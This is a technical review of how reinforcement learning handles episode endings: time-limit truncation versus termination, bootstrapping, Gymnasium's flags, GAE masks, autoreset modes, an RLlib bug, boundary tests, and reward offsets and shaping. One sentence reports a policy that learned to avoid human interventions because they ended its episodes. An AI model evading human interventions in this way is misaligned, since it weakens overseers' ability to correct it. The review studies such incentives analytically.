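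In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested the same correction with a different simulator and algorithm. They used TD3, which trains a policy and a critic on stored experience, with ten runs per setting and a 1,000-step limit. Bootstrapping at the limit helped most for a four-legged "ant" and a "half-cheetah", which reach the limit more readily than the other robots. The half-cheetah's episodes end only at the time limit, so without the correction every episode produces a false terminal state. Reda and colleagues, too, report their results only as curves. The two studies agree despite using different simulators and algorithms, so the effect is unlikely to depend on one piece of software, but both use simple simulated bodies.

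### Old experience with false endings

Many algorithms store past transitions in a *replay buffer* and train on random samples from it. A transition wrongly marked as terminal then affects many updates, because the algorithm can sample it again long after the policy has changed.

Pardo and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with a fixed start and goal, a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. Zhang and Sutton had shown earlier that Q-learning does much worse in this task with larger replay buffers. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the decline over 30 seeds. When they changed only one thing, bootstrapping at the limit, learning became much faster and buffer size had almost no effect.

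The reward of −1 per step helps explain the result. Without discounting, a cell 50 steps from the goal should have a value of −50. If the time limit stops an episode just after the agent leaves that cell, and the algorithm counts this as an end, the target is −1, as though the cell were next to the goal. An untrained agent wanders until the limit in many episodes, so it stores many such transitions, and a large buffer keeps them longer.

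Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train thousands of simulated legged robots at once, resetting each one after 20 seconds. Their critic could learn to predict falls from a robot's posture, but it could not predict time-outs because its inputs did not include the elapsed time. They therefore added the critic's estimate of the remaining value to the reward at each time-out. PPO discards each batch of data after brief use, so that estimate has no time to become outdated.

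If a replay buffer stores the estimated value after a time-out, that estimate goes out of date as the critic and policy change. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) worked with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses stored experience. Their version stores the last state before the reset and recomputes its value whenever it samples the transition. Together with changes to exploration and the use of n-step targets, this brought SAC level with PPO across several legged robots. They did not test the time-out change separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

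Bootstrapping at time limits in training is now routine in this kind of work. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "standard off-policy practice". Off-policy algorithms learn from data collected by other policies, including earlier versions of their own.

### Running past the limit

Bootstrapping requires a critic that has already learned something, because a critic with random weights has no useful estimate of future rewards. In *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to imitate an expert, ran it to collect returns, and fitted the critic to those returns before starting PPO. Since they could not yet bootstrap from the critic, they let the simulation run beyond the usual time limit and counted the rewards directly.

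Discounting determines how far it has to run. If no reward is larger than r_max, everything after n further steps is worth at most r_max × γⁿ/(1 − γ). Setting this equal to the largest acceptable error τ and solving for n gives the extended limit, rounded up to a whole step:

T_ext = T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ

For rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and an acceptable error of 1, the extension is 459 steps, so a limit of 1,000 becomes 1,459. Every return that starts within the first 1,000 steps is then accurate to within 1. With γ = 0.999, the same accuracy requires 6,905 extra steps, nearly seven times the original limit.

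Across 15 simulated tasks, training with the extended limit needed 10.4 per cent fewer environment steps on average than the same method without it. Kernbach and colleagues report only the average, so it is unclear which tasks benefited. The comparison also does not show whether a partly trained critic could have supplied the missing value more efficiently. The method needs an environment that can keep running, so it cannot be used with recorded data.

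### Recorded episodes that simply stop

Recordings of robot arms are a harder case. An operator lets the arm try to put a bowl on a plate and stops it after 250 steps if it hasn't succeeded. Some of these episodes were hopeless and others would have succeeded a few seconds later, but the recording shows only that time ran out.

Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, estimate values from such recordings without access to the policy that produced them. "Liveness" here means that the system eventually reaches a goal. They give each state a label l(s), which is −1 if the task is complete and 1 otherwise, and define

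V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ × min{l(s), V(s′)}

Lower values are better, and a state k steps before success has a value of 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.993, that is about −0.41 at 50 steps and 0.51 at 200. If an episode never reaches the goal, every state in it has a value of 1, the same as a state where failure is certain.

The method corrects this in two stages. It first computes values from the successful episodes alone, then uses those values in place of the labels and evaluates all the episodes again. Suppose an arm picks up the bowl, drops it and runs out of time. The frames in which it holds the bowl look like frames from successful episodes, where the value was perhaps −0.41. Taking the minimum gives these frames −0.41 instead of 1, and earlier frames in the episode improve as well. Frames after the drop keep a value of 1 if they resemble nothing in a successful episode.

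Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and on cloth folding by a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely. Half of the episodes in each dataset had timed out. They converted each method's values into predicted numbers of steps to success and scored these predictions in two ways. A frame in the final stretch of a successful episode counts as correct if the prediction is shorter than the length of that stretch. A frame in a timed-out episode counts as correct if the prediction exceeds a typical length for the task.

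| Task and method | Correct frames, successful episodes | Correct frames, timed-out episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate, two stages | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| Bowl on plate, first formula only | 84.0% | 97.7% |
| Bowl on plate, Monte Carlo | 70.1% | 99.9% |
| Nut on peg, two stages | 72.8% | 89.1% |
| Nut on peg, first formula only | 62.8% | 92.2% |
| Nut on peg, Monte Carlo | 56.3% | 93.4% |
| Cloth folding, two stages | 64.3% | 92.3% |
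| Cloth folding, first formula only | 30.4% | 97.1% |
| Cloth folding, Monte Carlo | 20.0% | 99.1% |

The second stage makes the estimates more optimistic, which helps on successful episodes but hurts on timed-out ones. The gain was largest for cloth folding, where the operator often recovered from mistakes. It was smaller for the nut task, because the policy could not recover after dropping the nut.

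Neither score shows how much of the optimism is justified. A method that always predicted immediate success would get a perfect score on the successful episodes. On the timed-out episodes, a frame counts against the method even if the arm was about to succeed when the operator stopped it, so this score has the same bias that the method is meant to remove. The Monte Carlo baseline also received a large penalty at every time-out, which amounts to treating them all as failures. Wang and colleagues do not report a comparison with TD learning that bootstraps from the last frame.

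The method has its own bias. Taking the minimum keeps the better value, so a grasp that leads to success in half of the episodes gets roughly the value of the successful half. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that similar-looking states can make the estimates too optimistic, and that they cannot yet predict by how much for a given dataset.

### When the critic is unreliable at the cut-off

Bootstrapping replaces a known error with an unknown one. For the robot that stands upright forever, the state at the cut-off is worth 100. If the critic estimates it at 60, the value 50 steps earlier is 39.5 + 0.605 × 60, or about 75.8. That is 24.2 too low, but much closer to the true value of 100 than the 39.5 given by counting the cut-off as an end. In this example, any estimate between 0 and 200 is better than using zero. An estimate of 300 is worse, and it raises the targets for all the states before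 the cut-off.

The estimate can also fail to improve with training. Suppose a robot always starts at the same point, advances one metre per step and stops after 50 steps. It reaches the 50-metre mark in every episode but never takes a step from there, so if values are stored in a table, the entry for that position keeps its initial value. If that value is zero, bootstrapping gives the same target as treating the cut-off as an end. A neural critic would instead extrapolate from nearby states, with no data to check the result.

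Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states. If some episodes begin at forty or sixty metres, the robot will sometimes walk past the fifty-metre mark, and the critic can learn the value of that position.

They also give several reasons why agents without a clock often perform well. The limit may be so long that episodes rarely reach it, or the discount factor may be low enough to hide the inconsistency. The observations may also contain an indirect clock, such as the distance a robot has covered. In such cases the correction may bring little benefit, so an experiment can succeed without it even if the time limit was handled incorrectly.

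### Limits with more than one purpose

Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated hopper to leap at the end of the episode in one experiment and to hop indefinitely in another, using the same body and the same 300-step episodes. The correct behavior depends on what the designer wants, so it can't be determined from the simulator's code.

Researchers do not always say whether a time limit is part of the task. A benchmark that adds up rewards over 1,000 steps defines a task with an end, so a leap at step 999 would raise the score even if the robot then fell. But many people who use the benchmark want robots that keep walking. A robot arm may be limited to 250 steps only because its operator does not want to wait longer, in which case the value after the limit is not zero. If the same arm works on a production line that moves on after 250 steps, the limit is part of the task. A cap on the length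 of a language model's answer may likewise be part of the task or only a practical limit.

A time boundary can also affect value estimates without ending the episode. Liu and Jing (2026), in *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning*, study agents in which a high-level policy picks a subgoal every H steps and a low-level policy pursues it. The critic receives the number of steps until the next choice. The target includes the value of continuing towards the same subgoal with one step fewer, unless only one step is left, in which case it includes the discounted value of the next subgoal. The agent needs to know how much time remains, as it does when a time limit is part of the task, but the value at the boundary is not zero because the task continues.

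In a simulated task where a four-legged robot must move an object to cross a gap, Liu and Jing's method succeeded in 32.8 per cent of trials, against 9.6 per cent for an earlier hierarchical algorithm. Every version of the method they compared had the clock, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from the clock.

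## How does training software record the end of an episode, and what errors follow?

OpenAI's Gym, the library from which Gymnasium later split off, made it easy to overlook why an episode had ended. After every step, it returned an observation, a reward, a flag called `done`, and a dictionary of extra information called `info`. The flag was true whenever the environment needed a reset, whether because a robot had fallen or because time had run out. The cause was available only under a separate key in `info`.

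Many programmers therefore wrote the target as r + γ(1 − done)V(s′), which treats every time-out as a terminal state. On 21 July 2022 the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (a deep Q-network, or DQN, is Q-learning with a neural network as the critic). Only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents library handled both kinds of ending correctly. Four web pages are a small sample, but the Foundation also found the error in a large number of other implementations, and blamed missing documentation.

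### From one flag to two

Version 0.26 of Gym replaced `done` with two flags, `terminated` and `truncated`, and Gymnasium kept them. The target becomes r + γ(1 − terminated)V(s′). If a robot falls on the step when time runs out, both flags can be true. The target is then r, which is correct because the fall ends the task regardless of the time limit.

The Foundation considered keeping one flag and storing more in it, either as a custom true-or-false value that also encoded why the episode ended or as an integer with four possible states. It rejected both designs because old programs would have kept running without using the new information. Adding a fifth item to the output breaks old programs, so programmers have to revisit the code.

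TensorFlow Agents returns a discount factor in place of `done`, which resembles White's proposal to attach the discount to each transition. The Foundation objected that this change too would make it hard to tell whether a tutorial had been updated. It also argued that Gym describes only environments, and that a discount belongs to the method used to solve them. In White's formulation, however, the discount is part of the task's definition.

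Neither interface prevents mistakes. Mava, a library for training several agents together, supplies a discount and a separate signal that marks the last step of an episode. In April 2024 sash-a, a contributor, wrote that Mava's PPO programs still handled the distinction wrongly. The programs needed to use the discount to calculate advantages and the last-step signal to clear the network's memory between episodes.

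Gymnasium users can reintroduce the old error. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* suggests the line `done = terminated or truncated` as a simple way to update old code. That works for deciding when to reset, but a programmer who keeps the old target formula still treats time-outs as terminal states.

The environment's designer also has to decide whether a time limit is part of the task. Gymnasium's standard time-limit wrapper, an add-on placed around an environment, always reports truncation. If the limit is part of the task, the designer has to report termination instead, and can use another wrapper, `TimeAwareObservation`, to add the current time step to the observation.

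### Two masks for advantages

PPO trains its policy on *advantages*. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which it beats the policy's average from that state. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) estimates this from a sequence of TD errors. Writing rₜ for the reward of step t, the calculation is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλAₜ₊₁

The program works backwards from the last step. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later TD errors count. With λ = 0 the advantage is the one-step TD error, and with λ = 1 it is the actual return minus V(sₜ).

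An episode's end affects both lines, but for different reasons. Only termination removes the next state's value. Any ending, including truncation, must stop the backward sum, because the next row of data belongs to another episode. Let dₜ be 1 if step t terminated the episode, and let eₜ be 1 if the episode ended there for any reason. Then

δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − dₜ)V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + γλ(1 − eₜ)Aₜ₊₁

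Suppose a standing robot receives a reward of 1 per step, γ is 0.9, and the critic gives every state a value of 10. These values are correct if the robot can stand forever. When a training limit stops the episode, the advantage at the last step is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0, so the action was neither better nor worse than expected.

If the program treats the time-out as termination, the last advantage is 1 − 10 = −9. The step before has a TD error of 0, but its advantage is 0.9 × 0.95 × (−9), or about −7.7. Ten steps before the end, the advantage is still −1.9. PPO then makes all these actions less likely, although none of them was a mistake.

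Replacing `done` with `terminated` everywhere is enough for a one-step target, but it causes a different error in GAE. The backward sum no longer stops at the truncated step, so advantages from the next episode flow into the old one. If the next episode opens with a stumble that has an advantage of −6, the truncated step receives 0.855 × (−6), or about −5.1, for something that happened after the reset.

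Some libraries take both flags as separate inputs. PyTorch's TorchRL passes `done` and `terminated` to an advantage function, while MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.rl_utils.value_functions* uses `absorbing` and `last`. In *Enhancing Termination and Truncation Handling in CleanRL's PPO Algorithm*, Josh00-Lu proposed adding the distinction to another popular implementation. When asked, Josh00-Lu said the change had made a huge difference, especially on MuJoCo tasks. The controlled comparisons by Pardo and colleagues are stronger evidence than that reply.

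### Where the stored data stop

PPO typically collects a fixed number of steps, such as 128, from each copy of the environment and stores them in a *rollout buffer*. Each copy's row in the buffer may hold several episodes and often ends partway through one. The end of the row is then a boundary that is neither termination nor truncation, because the episode continues from the same place in the next buffer.

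Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a library of fast GPU routines for these calculations, gives explicit rules for all three boundaries. For GAE they are:

| Boundary | Next value in the TD error | Backward sum |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | 0 | Stops |
| Truncation | Value of the last state before the reset | Stops |
| End of the buffer during an episode | Value of the next state, just outside the buffer | Starts from 0 |

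At the end of the buffer, the last TD error already includes the critic's estimate of future rewards. If a programmer also starts the backward sum from that estimate, the program counts it twice. In the standing-robot example, the last advantage becomes 0.855 × 10 = 8.55 instead of 0, and the one before it becomes 7.3. If the episode is truncated on the buffer's final step, Zehnder applies the truncation rule, which also avoids double counting.

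The correct starting value depends on the algorithm. Some methods train the critic on the *λ-return*, which mixes the critic's estimate with the return that follows:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)V(sₜ₊₁) + λGₜ₊₁]

Here the backward calculation should start from V(s_T), the estimate for the state just outside the buffer. With the same numbers, the last target is 1 + 0.45 + 8.55 = 10. Starting from 0 would drop the 8.55 and leave a target of 1.45. A truncation inside the buffer produces the same wrong target if the mask removes the λ part and nothing replaces it. Zehnder therefore gives the critic's estimate its full weight of γ at a truncated step.

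Zehnder points out that such errors often produce finite, plausible numbers, so a test that looks only for crashes or invalid values will pass.

A boundary also changes the weights in GAE, even when both masks are correct. GAE is equivalent to a weighted average of estimates that use one, two, three or more actual rewards, with weights 1 − λ, (1 − λ)λ, (1 − λ)λ² and so on. If only n steps remain, the n-step estimate also gets the weight of all the longer ones, for a total of λⁿ⁻¹. With λ = 0.95 and ten steps left, the ten-step estimate has 63 per cent of the weight, compared with 3 per cent if there were no boundary.

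*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) identifies this concentration and reports that correcting the weights can substantially improve results where the end of an episode carries a strong signal, as in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. After a termination, the longer estimates would all equal the complete return. The concentration in that case makes the advantage noisier but is not a masking error. At the end of a buffer, by contrast, the longer estimates would have used rewards that the program has not yet collected.

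### Automatic resets

Training software often runs many copies of an environment in parallel, an arrangement called a *vectorised environment*. The copies finish their episodes at different times. Waiting for the slowest would waste computing time, so the software usually resets each copy as it finishes. The reset mode determines which observation the training program receives at that moment.

Towers (2025), in *Deep Dive*, describes the three modes that Gymnasium has supported since version 1.1:

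| Mode | Observation returned when an episode ends | What the training program must do |
|---|---|---|
| Next-step | The final one of the old episode | Ignore the following step, which only performs the reset |
| Same-step | The first one of the new episode | Fetch the final one from `info`, under the key `final_obs` |
| Disabled | The final one of the old episode | Reset the finished copies itself |

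The Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.vector.vector_env* gives next-step as the current default. Before version 1.0, vectorised environments used the same-step method and kept the final observation under a different key, `final_observation`.

In same-step mode, a program that bootstraps from the returned observation uses the value of the new episode's first state instead of the old episode's final state. Suppose the standing robot's final state is worth 10 and the new episode starts from an unsteady pose worth 4. The advantage at the time-out should be 0, but the program computes 1 + 0.9 × 4 − 10 = −5.4. The mask prevents this error at a termination.

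Many programs rescale observations before the critic receives them. Towers explains that several of Gymnasium's wrappers did not support same-step mode in version 1.1 because they would have left the observation under `final_obs` unscaled. The current base class for such wrappers raises an error if the environment uses that mode.

Next-step mode correctly returns the old episode's final observation, but it then adds a step that isn't part of the task. The agent chooses an action from that final state, and the environment ignores the action and returns the first state of the new episode. If a program stores this as an ordinary transition, the critic learns that a robot that has fallen or reached its time limit moves to the starting position. With ten-step episodes, one in eleven stored transitions is false.

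For PPO, *The Value of Autoresetting* recommends masking the false step out of the training loss. If an episode ends on the last row of one buffer, the false step is the first row of the next, so the program has to carry the end-of-episode flag into the next buffer. The page's sample code appears to invert the mask for that first row, so it keeps false steps there and discards valid ones.

According to the same page, people accept this inconvenience because next-step mode can be faster. In a synchronised batch, same-step mode makes every copy wait while the finished ones reset, which is slow for Atari games and physics simulators. Next-step mode resets the finished copies while the others take an ordinary step. When resets are quick, the two modes run at nearly the same speed, and same-step mode has the advantage that every stored step is valid.

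Training code written for one autoreset mode does not work with another, and libraries use different modes. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* fixes the mode to same-step. Code written for Gymnasium's default mode will therefore bootstrap from new starting states when run on ManiSkill, and discard the real first step of every episode. Gymnasium's environments should declare their mode under `autoreset_mode` in their metadata, so a program can check it before training.

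A replay buffer can lose the final observation even after the program has fetched it. *Truncation not handled correctly when optimize_memory_usage=True* (2024) describes a memory-saving option that keeps one list of observations instead of separate lists for current and next observations. If the buffer takes the next observation from the following entry, a truncated episode appears to continue into the start of another episode.

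Datasets that keep only `done` don't show whether an episode reached a terminal state or was cut off. If many episodes stop at exactly 1,000 steps, most of them probably reached a time limit, but in some the robot may have fallen on that step.

### A disputed flag in RLlib

RLlib is the reinforcement learning library of Ray, a framework for distributed computing. It adds an artificial step to the end of each episode to hold the critic's estimate for the final state. This step repeats the last observation and action, with a reward of 0, according to the forum post *How valuable are bootstraped values for PPO training*.

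Another post on the forum, *PPO bug*, reported that the flags around this step were wrong. The user built a task in which state A leads to state B, and the step from B gives a reward of 1 and terminates the episode. With λ = 0, γ = 0.99 and a value of 0.95 for B, the target for A should be 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94, but RLlib returned 0.

RLlib had set the termination flag on the row for B as well as on the added row. In Gymnasium, a flag beside B means that the step taken from B ended the episode. RLlib's calculation instead treated B itself as terminal and removed B's value from A's target. The same thing happens in White's three-state chain when the discount of 0 is attached to s₃.

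The λ-return formula gives the amount missing from A's target as γ(1 − λ) × 0.95. This is 0.94 at λ = 0, about 0.05 at λ = 0.95, and zero at λ = 1. The user's case was therefore extreme, and a test at λ = 1 would not have revealed the problem.

The only reply in the forum thread came from a bot, which called the behaviour a "known subtlety", so the thread does not confirm it. Better confirmation came in January 2026, when MatthewCWeston (2026) proposed a code change in *Fix two substantial edge cases in PPO's value target calculation* and also reported that RLlib marked episodes as terminated when they had only been cut off.

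A member of the Ray project tested this with an environment that counts from 0 to 10 and gives a reward of 1 per step. In complete episodes, the target for state 5 was 4.9. In an episode that data collection cut off just after the step from state 5, the target was 1.0. The untrained critic's estimate for state 6 was only 0.03, so even the correct calculation would have given about 1.03. The error would have been hard to see in the first batch and would have grown as the critic learned.

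The reviewer first suspected another part of the code, then agreed that the flags were wrong and that the proposed solution was correct. Another user wrote that the cut-off error seemed to "massively affect" performance, but gave no measurements. The reviewer also worried that the change would break V-trace, a method that corrects for data collected by a slightly older policy. V-trace appeared to need the existing flags, so MatthewCWeston suggested a setting to switch between the two conventions.

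A maintainer had confirmed the error, but the proposed fix was still open in late January 2026. The release notes for Ray 2.54.0 and 2.55.0 do not list it among the RLlib fixes.

### Tests for the boundaries

Small examples with known answers can catch most of these errors. The tests below use a reward of 1, γ = 0.9, λ = 0.95 and a value of 10 for every state, unless the table gives other numbers.

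| Test | Correct result | Sign of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Truncate an episode | Last advantage 0 | −9: the program treats truncation as termination |
| Terminate an episode, then repeat with both flags true | Last advantage −9 | 0: the terminal mask is missing or truncation overrides it |
| Truncate an episode when the next one starts from a state worth 4 | Last advantage 0 | −5.4: the program uses the value of the new start |
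| Put two episodes in one row and change the rewards in the later one | Earlier advantages stay the same | Any change: the backward sum crosses the boundary |
| End the buffer during an episode | Last advantage 0 | 8.55: the program counts the next value twice |
| Run RLlib's two-state case with λ = 0 and γ = 0.99 | Target for A about 0.94 | 0: the flag is one row too early |

The third test needs a different value for the new episode's first state, because otherwise code that uses the wrong state would still give the right answer. Repeating the tests with several values of λ is also worthwhile, as the RLlib case shows.

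A programmer can check for errors from next-step resets by counting the training rows. If every episode lasts exactly ten steps, 110 calls to the environment should produce 100 usable transitions. If all 110 enter the loss, the program is training on the ten false steps.

*Truncation not handled correctly when optimize_memory_usage=True* includes a simple check for a replay buffer. The program records every pair of consecutive observations that actually occurred, draws 10,000 samples from the buffer, and stops with an error if any sampled pair is not in the record. For faster or more complicated code, Zehnder compares every routine with an independent version that processes the steps one at a time.

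## How does the sign of the reward make an agent seek or avoid the end?

The value after a terminal state is zero, so ending an episode lowers an agent's return if the expected remaining rewards are positive and raises it if they are negative. *Survival bias* is the incentive to prolong an episode when rewards per step are positive, and *termination bias* is the incentive to end it when they are negative. A robot that picks the plan with the highest return may therefore crash on purpose to avoid further negative rewards, even if the training program handles every episode boundary correctly and the critic's estimates are exact.

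### When ending is the better plan

Suppose a robot can end its episode on this step for a final reward F, or continue forever for a reward of r per step. Continuing is worth r/(1 − γ), so ending now is better when

F > r / (1 − γ)

The robot could also continue for T steps and then end the episode. The return for that plan is

r/(1 − γ) + γᵀ [F − r/(1 − γ)]

The factor γᵀ shrinks as T grows, so each step of waiting lowers the return if F is above the threshold, where the bracket is positive, and raises it if F is below. With a constant reward, the best plan is therefore to end at once or never, unless F equals the threshold, in which case the timing makes no difference.

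Designers often give a robot a small negative reward at each step to make it hurry. With r = −0.1 and γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth −10, so the robot does better by crashing than by surviving if the crash penalty is smaller than 10. A crash penalty of 2 is too small even though it is 20 times the per-step penalty, because the robot receives it only once.

A goal does not necessarily help. Suppose the robot can walk for 100 steps at the same cost and then receive 10 for reaching a goal. The return is

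−0.1 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰)/(1 − 0.99) + 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10 ≈ −6.3 + 3.7 ≈ −2.7

Crashing at once for −2 is better than making the 100-step trip to the goal. The robot should walk to the goal only if it is within 91 steps. With γ = 0.999, the 100-step trip is worth about −0.5, which is better than crashing, so the best behaviour depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards.

An unskilled robot has even more reason to crash. If its current policy takes 300 steps to reach the goal, the trip is worth about −9. The robot may then learn to crash before it learns to walk well, even where a skilled robot would do better by walking.

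Positive rewards can cause the opposite problem. With γ = 0.99, the corridor robot should leave, because going through the door gives a reward of 200 and standing forever is worth 100. With γ = 0.999, standing forever is worth 1,000, so a robot that can stand safely should never leave. If standing still carries a 1 per cent risk of falling at each step, its value drops to about 90 and leaving is best again.

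Ending an episode can act as a penalty even if the designer doesn't add one. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), a policy learned to avoid human interventions because each one ended the episode, even though the interventions carried no penalty.

### Adding a constant to every reward

A *reward offset* is a constant c added to the reward for every step before the episode is over, including the final step. Over T steps, it adds

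c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

to the return, or cT if there is no discounting. This amount depends on T, so an offset can change the best policy when the agent controls how long the episode lasts.

If every possible run from a given state has the same length, adding a constant c to every reward changes every return from that state by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In a task that never ends, it adds c/(1 − γ) to every return, which also leaves the ranking unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these cases with a grid in which the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal. If the designer changes the reward to +1 per step, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

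The robot with the 100-step trip shows how sensitive behaviour can be to the offset. Here are the returns of its three plans, with γ = 0.99:

| Offset c | Crash at once | Walk to the goal | Stand forever | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | −2.7 | −10.0 | Crash |
| 0.1 | −1.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 | Walk |
| 0.3 | −1.7 | 16.4 | 20.0 | Stand |

The best plan switches from crashing to walking at an offset of about 0.011, and from walking to standing at about 0.202. The robot's body, the goal and the difference between any two single-step rewards stay the same.

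Some reward offsets are less obvious, such as the constant 1 that Walker2D gives for each healthy step. This reward stops when the walker falls, so it encourages the walker to stay up. In the half-cheetah task, where episodes end only at the time limit, the same constant would not change the best policy.

A constant can also enter the reward unintentionally. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that a reward learned from human preferences may contain an arbitrary constant, which can determine whether ending the episode is desirable.

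### The final payment that cancels an offset

An offset changes the ranking of plans because the agent stops receiving it when the episode ends. If the absorbing state also paid c on every step, all plans would receive the same constant forever. Those later payments would begin one step after the final action, so at the time of that action they are worth

γc + γ²c + γ³c + … = γc/(1 − γ)

The designer can add this amount to the final reward as a single payment. Discounted back to the start of a T-step episode, the payment and the offset together add

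c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) + γᵀ⁻¹ × γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

T has cancelled out, so the offset no longer favours long or short episodes.

With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the extra reward at termination is 29.7. The return is then 28.0 for crashing, 27.3 for walking to the goal and 20.0 for standing forever. Each return is exactly 30 higher than it was without the offset, so crashing is again the best plan. The extra reward preserves the original objective, even if that objective was a poor one.

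The extra reward that compensates for the lost offset belongs at every termination, whether success or failure, but not at a training time limit. A robot stopped by a time limit would otherwise have kept receiving the offset, and bootstrapping already includes those later rewards.

Without discounting, the formula has no finite value. Adding c to the reward at every step then adds cT to the return of an episode that lasts T steps, so a terminal reward that cancels this effect has to depend on T. If the task allows at most N steps, the designer can add c(N − T) to the reward at termination, which brings the total added to cN for every episode.

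*Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) recommends lowering the terminal value when rewards are positive, to keep the agent away from the end, and raising it when rewards are negative, to bring the end sooner. This is the opposite of the final reward that compensates for a constant offset, because that reward is positive when the offset is positive and makes ending more attractive. The paper aims to make a discounted agent behave more like one that maximises total reward, so it treats the per-step reward as a genuine reason to prolong or shorten the episode, whereas the compensating reward is for designers who added a constant and did not want it to affect the episode's length.

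### Rewarding progress without delaying the end

Designers can also try to guide an agent by rewarding progress. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example of a bicycle that needs four forward moves to reach a goal. The fourth earns 100, every other move earns −1, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for each of the first three forward moves, going forward and back earns 2 − 1 = 1. The bicycle can repeat this without limit, so it does better by never reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm that rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

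*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) distinguishes such repeated bonuses from a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone. The agent cannot keep collecting a one-time bonus, but the bonus may still change which route is best.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows that adding a reward to guide the agent leaves the best policy unchanged if the extra reward is the difference in potential described earlier, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). It also shows that any other addition can make a suboptimal policy look best in some MDP, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. If the bicycle's positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move adds 3 and a backward move subtracts 3. These cancel, so going forward and back gives a total reward of −2, as it did originally.

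The proof is short. The optimal action values satisfy

Q(s,a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, then adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the expectation, gives

Q(s,a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as the action value. Subtracting Φ(s) shifts every action's value in a state by the same amount, so the best action does not change.

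The proof also shows why the terminal potential has to be zero. No original or shaping rewards follow a terminal state, so its value is zero with or without shaping. The shaped value is the original value minus the potential, which for a terminal state is 0 − Φ(end), so Φ(end) must be zero. Grześ notes that Ng and colleagues left the shaping reward undefined for actions taken in a goal state. This is reasonable because the agent takes no actions there, but it leaves the goal's potential unspecified, and that potential affects the reward for the step into the goal.

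When γ is below 1, giving every terminal state the same non-zero potential k can change the optimal policy. It leaves an extra term, γᴺk, in the return of an N-step episode, so a positive k rewards the agent for finishing early. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that, in general, the leftover term must not depend on the agent's actions. Without discounting, an equal potential at every terminal state meets this condition as long as every policy eventually terminates.

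The final payment from the previous section turns out to be a special case of this rule. As Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out, adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). On an ordinary step, the difference in potential is then c. On a step into a terminal state, where the next potential is zero, it is

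−Φ = c/(1 − γ) = c + γc/(1 − γ)

which is the offset plus the final payment. A designer who adds only c on that last step has left out the zero terminal potential.

### Shaping at a time limit

The sources disagree about what the potential should be at a time limit. Grześ sets it to zero wherever a run stops, and Müller and Kudenko apply the same rule to truncated episodes. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the usual potential at a time limit because the last state is not terminal.

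Which rule is right depends on how the algorithm treats the time limit. If it counts the limit as an end, no later value will cancel the potential, so the potential has to be zero. If it bootstraps, the shaped critic estimates V(s′) − Φ(s′), and the potential in the last reward cancels the subtraction:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r − Φ(s) + γV(s′)

Setting Φ(s′) to zero in the reward while still bootstrapping from the shaped critic makes the target wrong by −γΦ(s′). If the last state has a potential of −0.5, the target is about 0.5 too high.

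### Why shaping can still encourage deaths during training

The guarantee applies to complete returns, but an agent early in training may respond to individual rewards before it has learned what follows them. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested PPO in a 9 × 9 grid divided by a line of lava with one gap. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward, while reaching the goal earns up to 1, depending on how quickly the agent gets there. One of their potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the initial distance, so it rises from −1 at the start towards zero near the goal.

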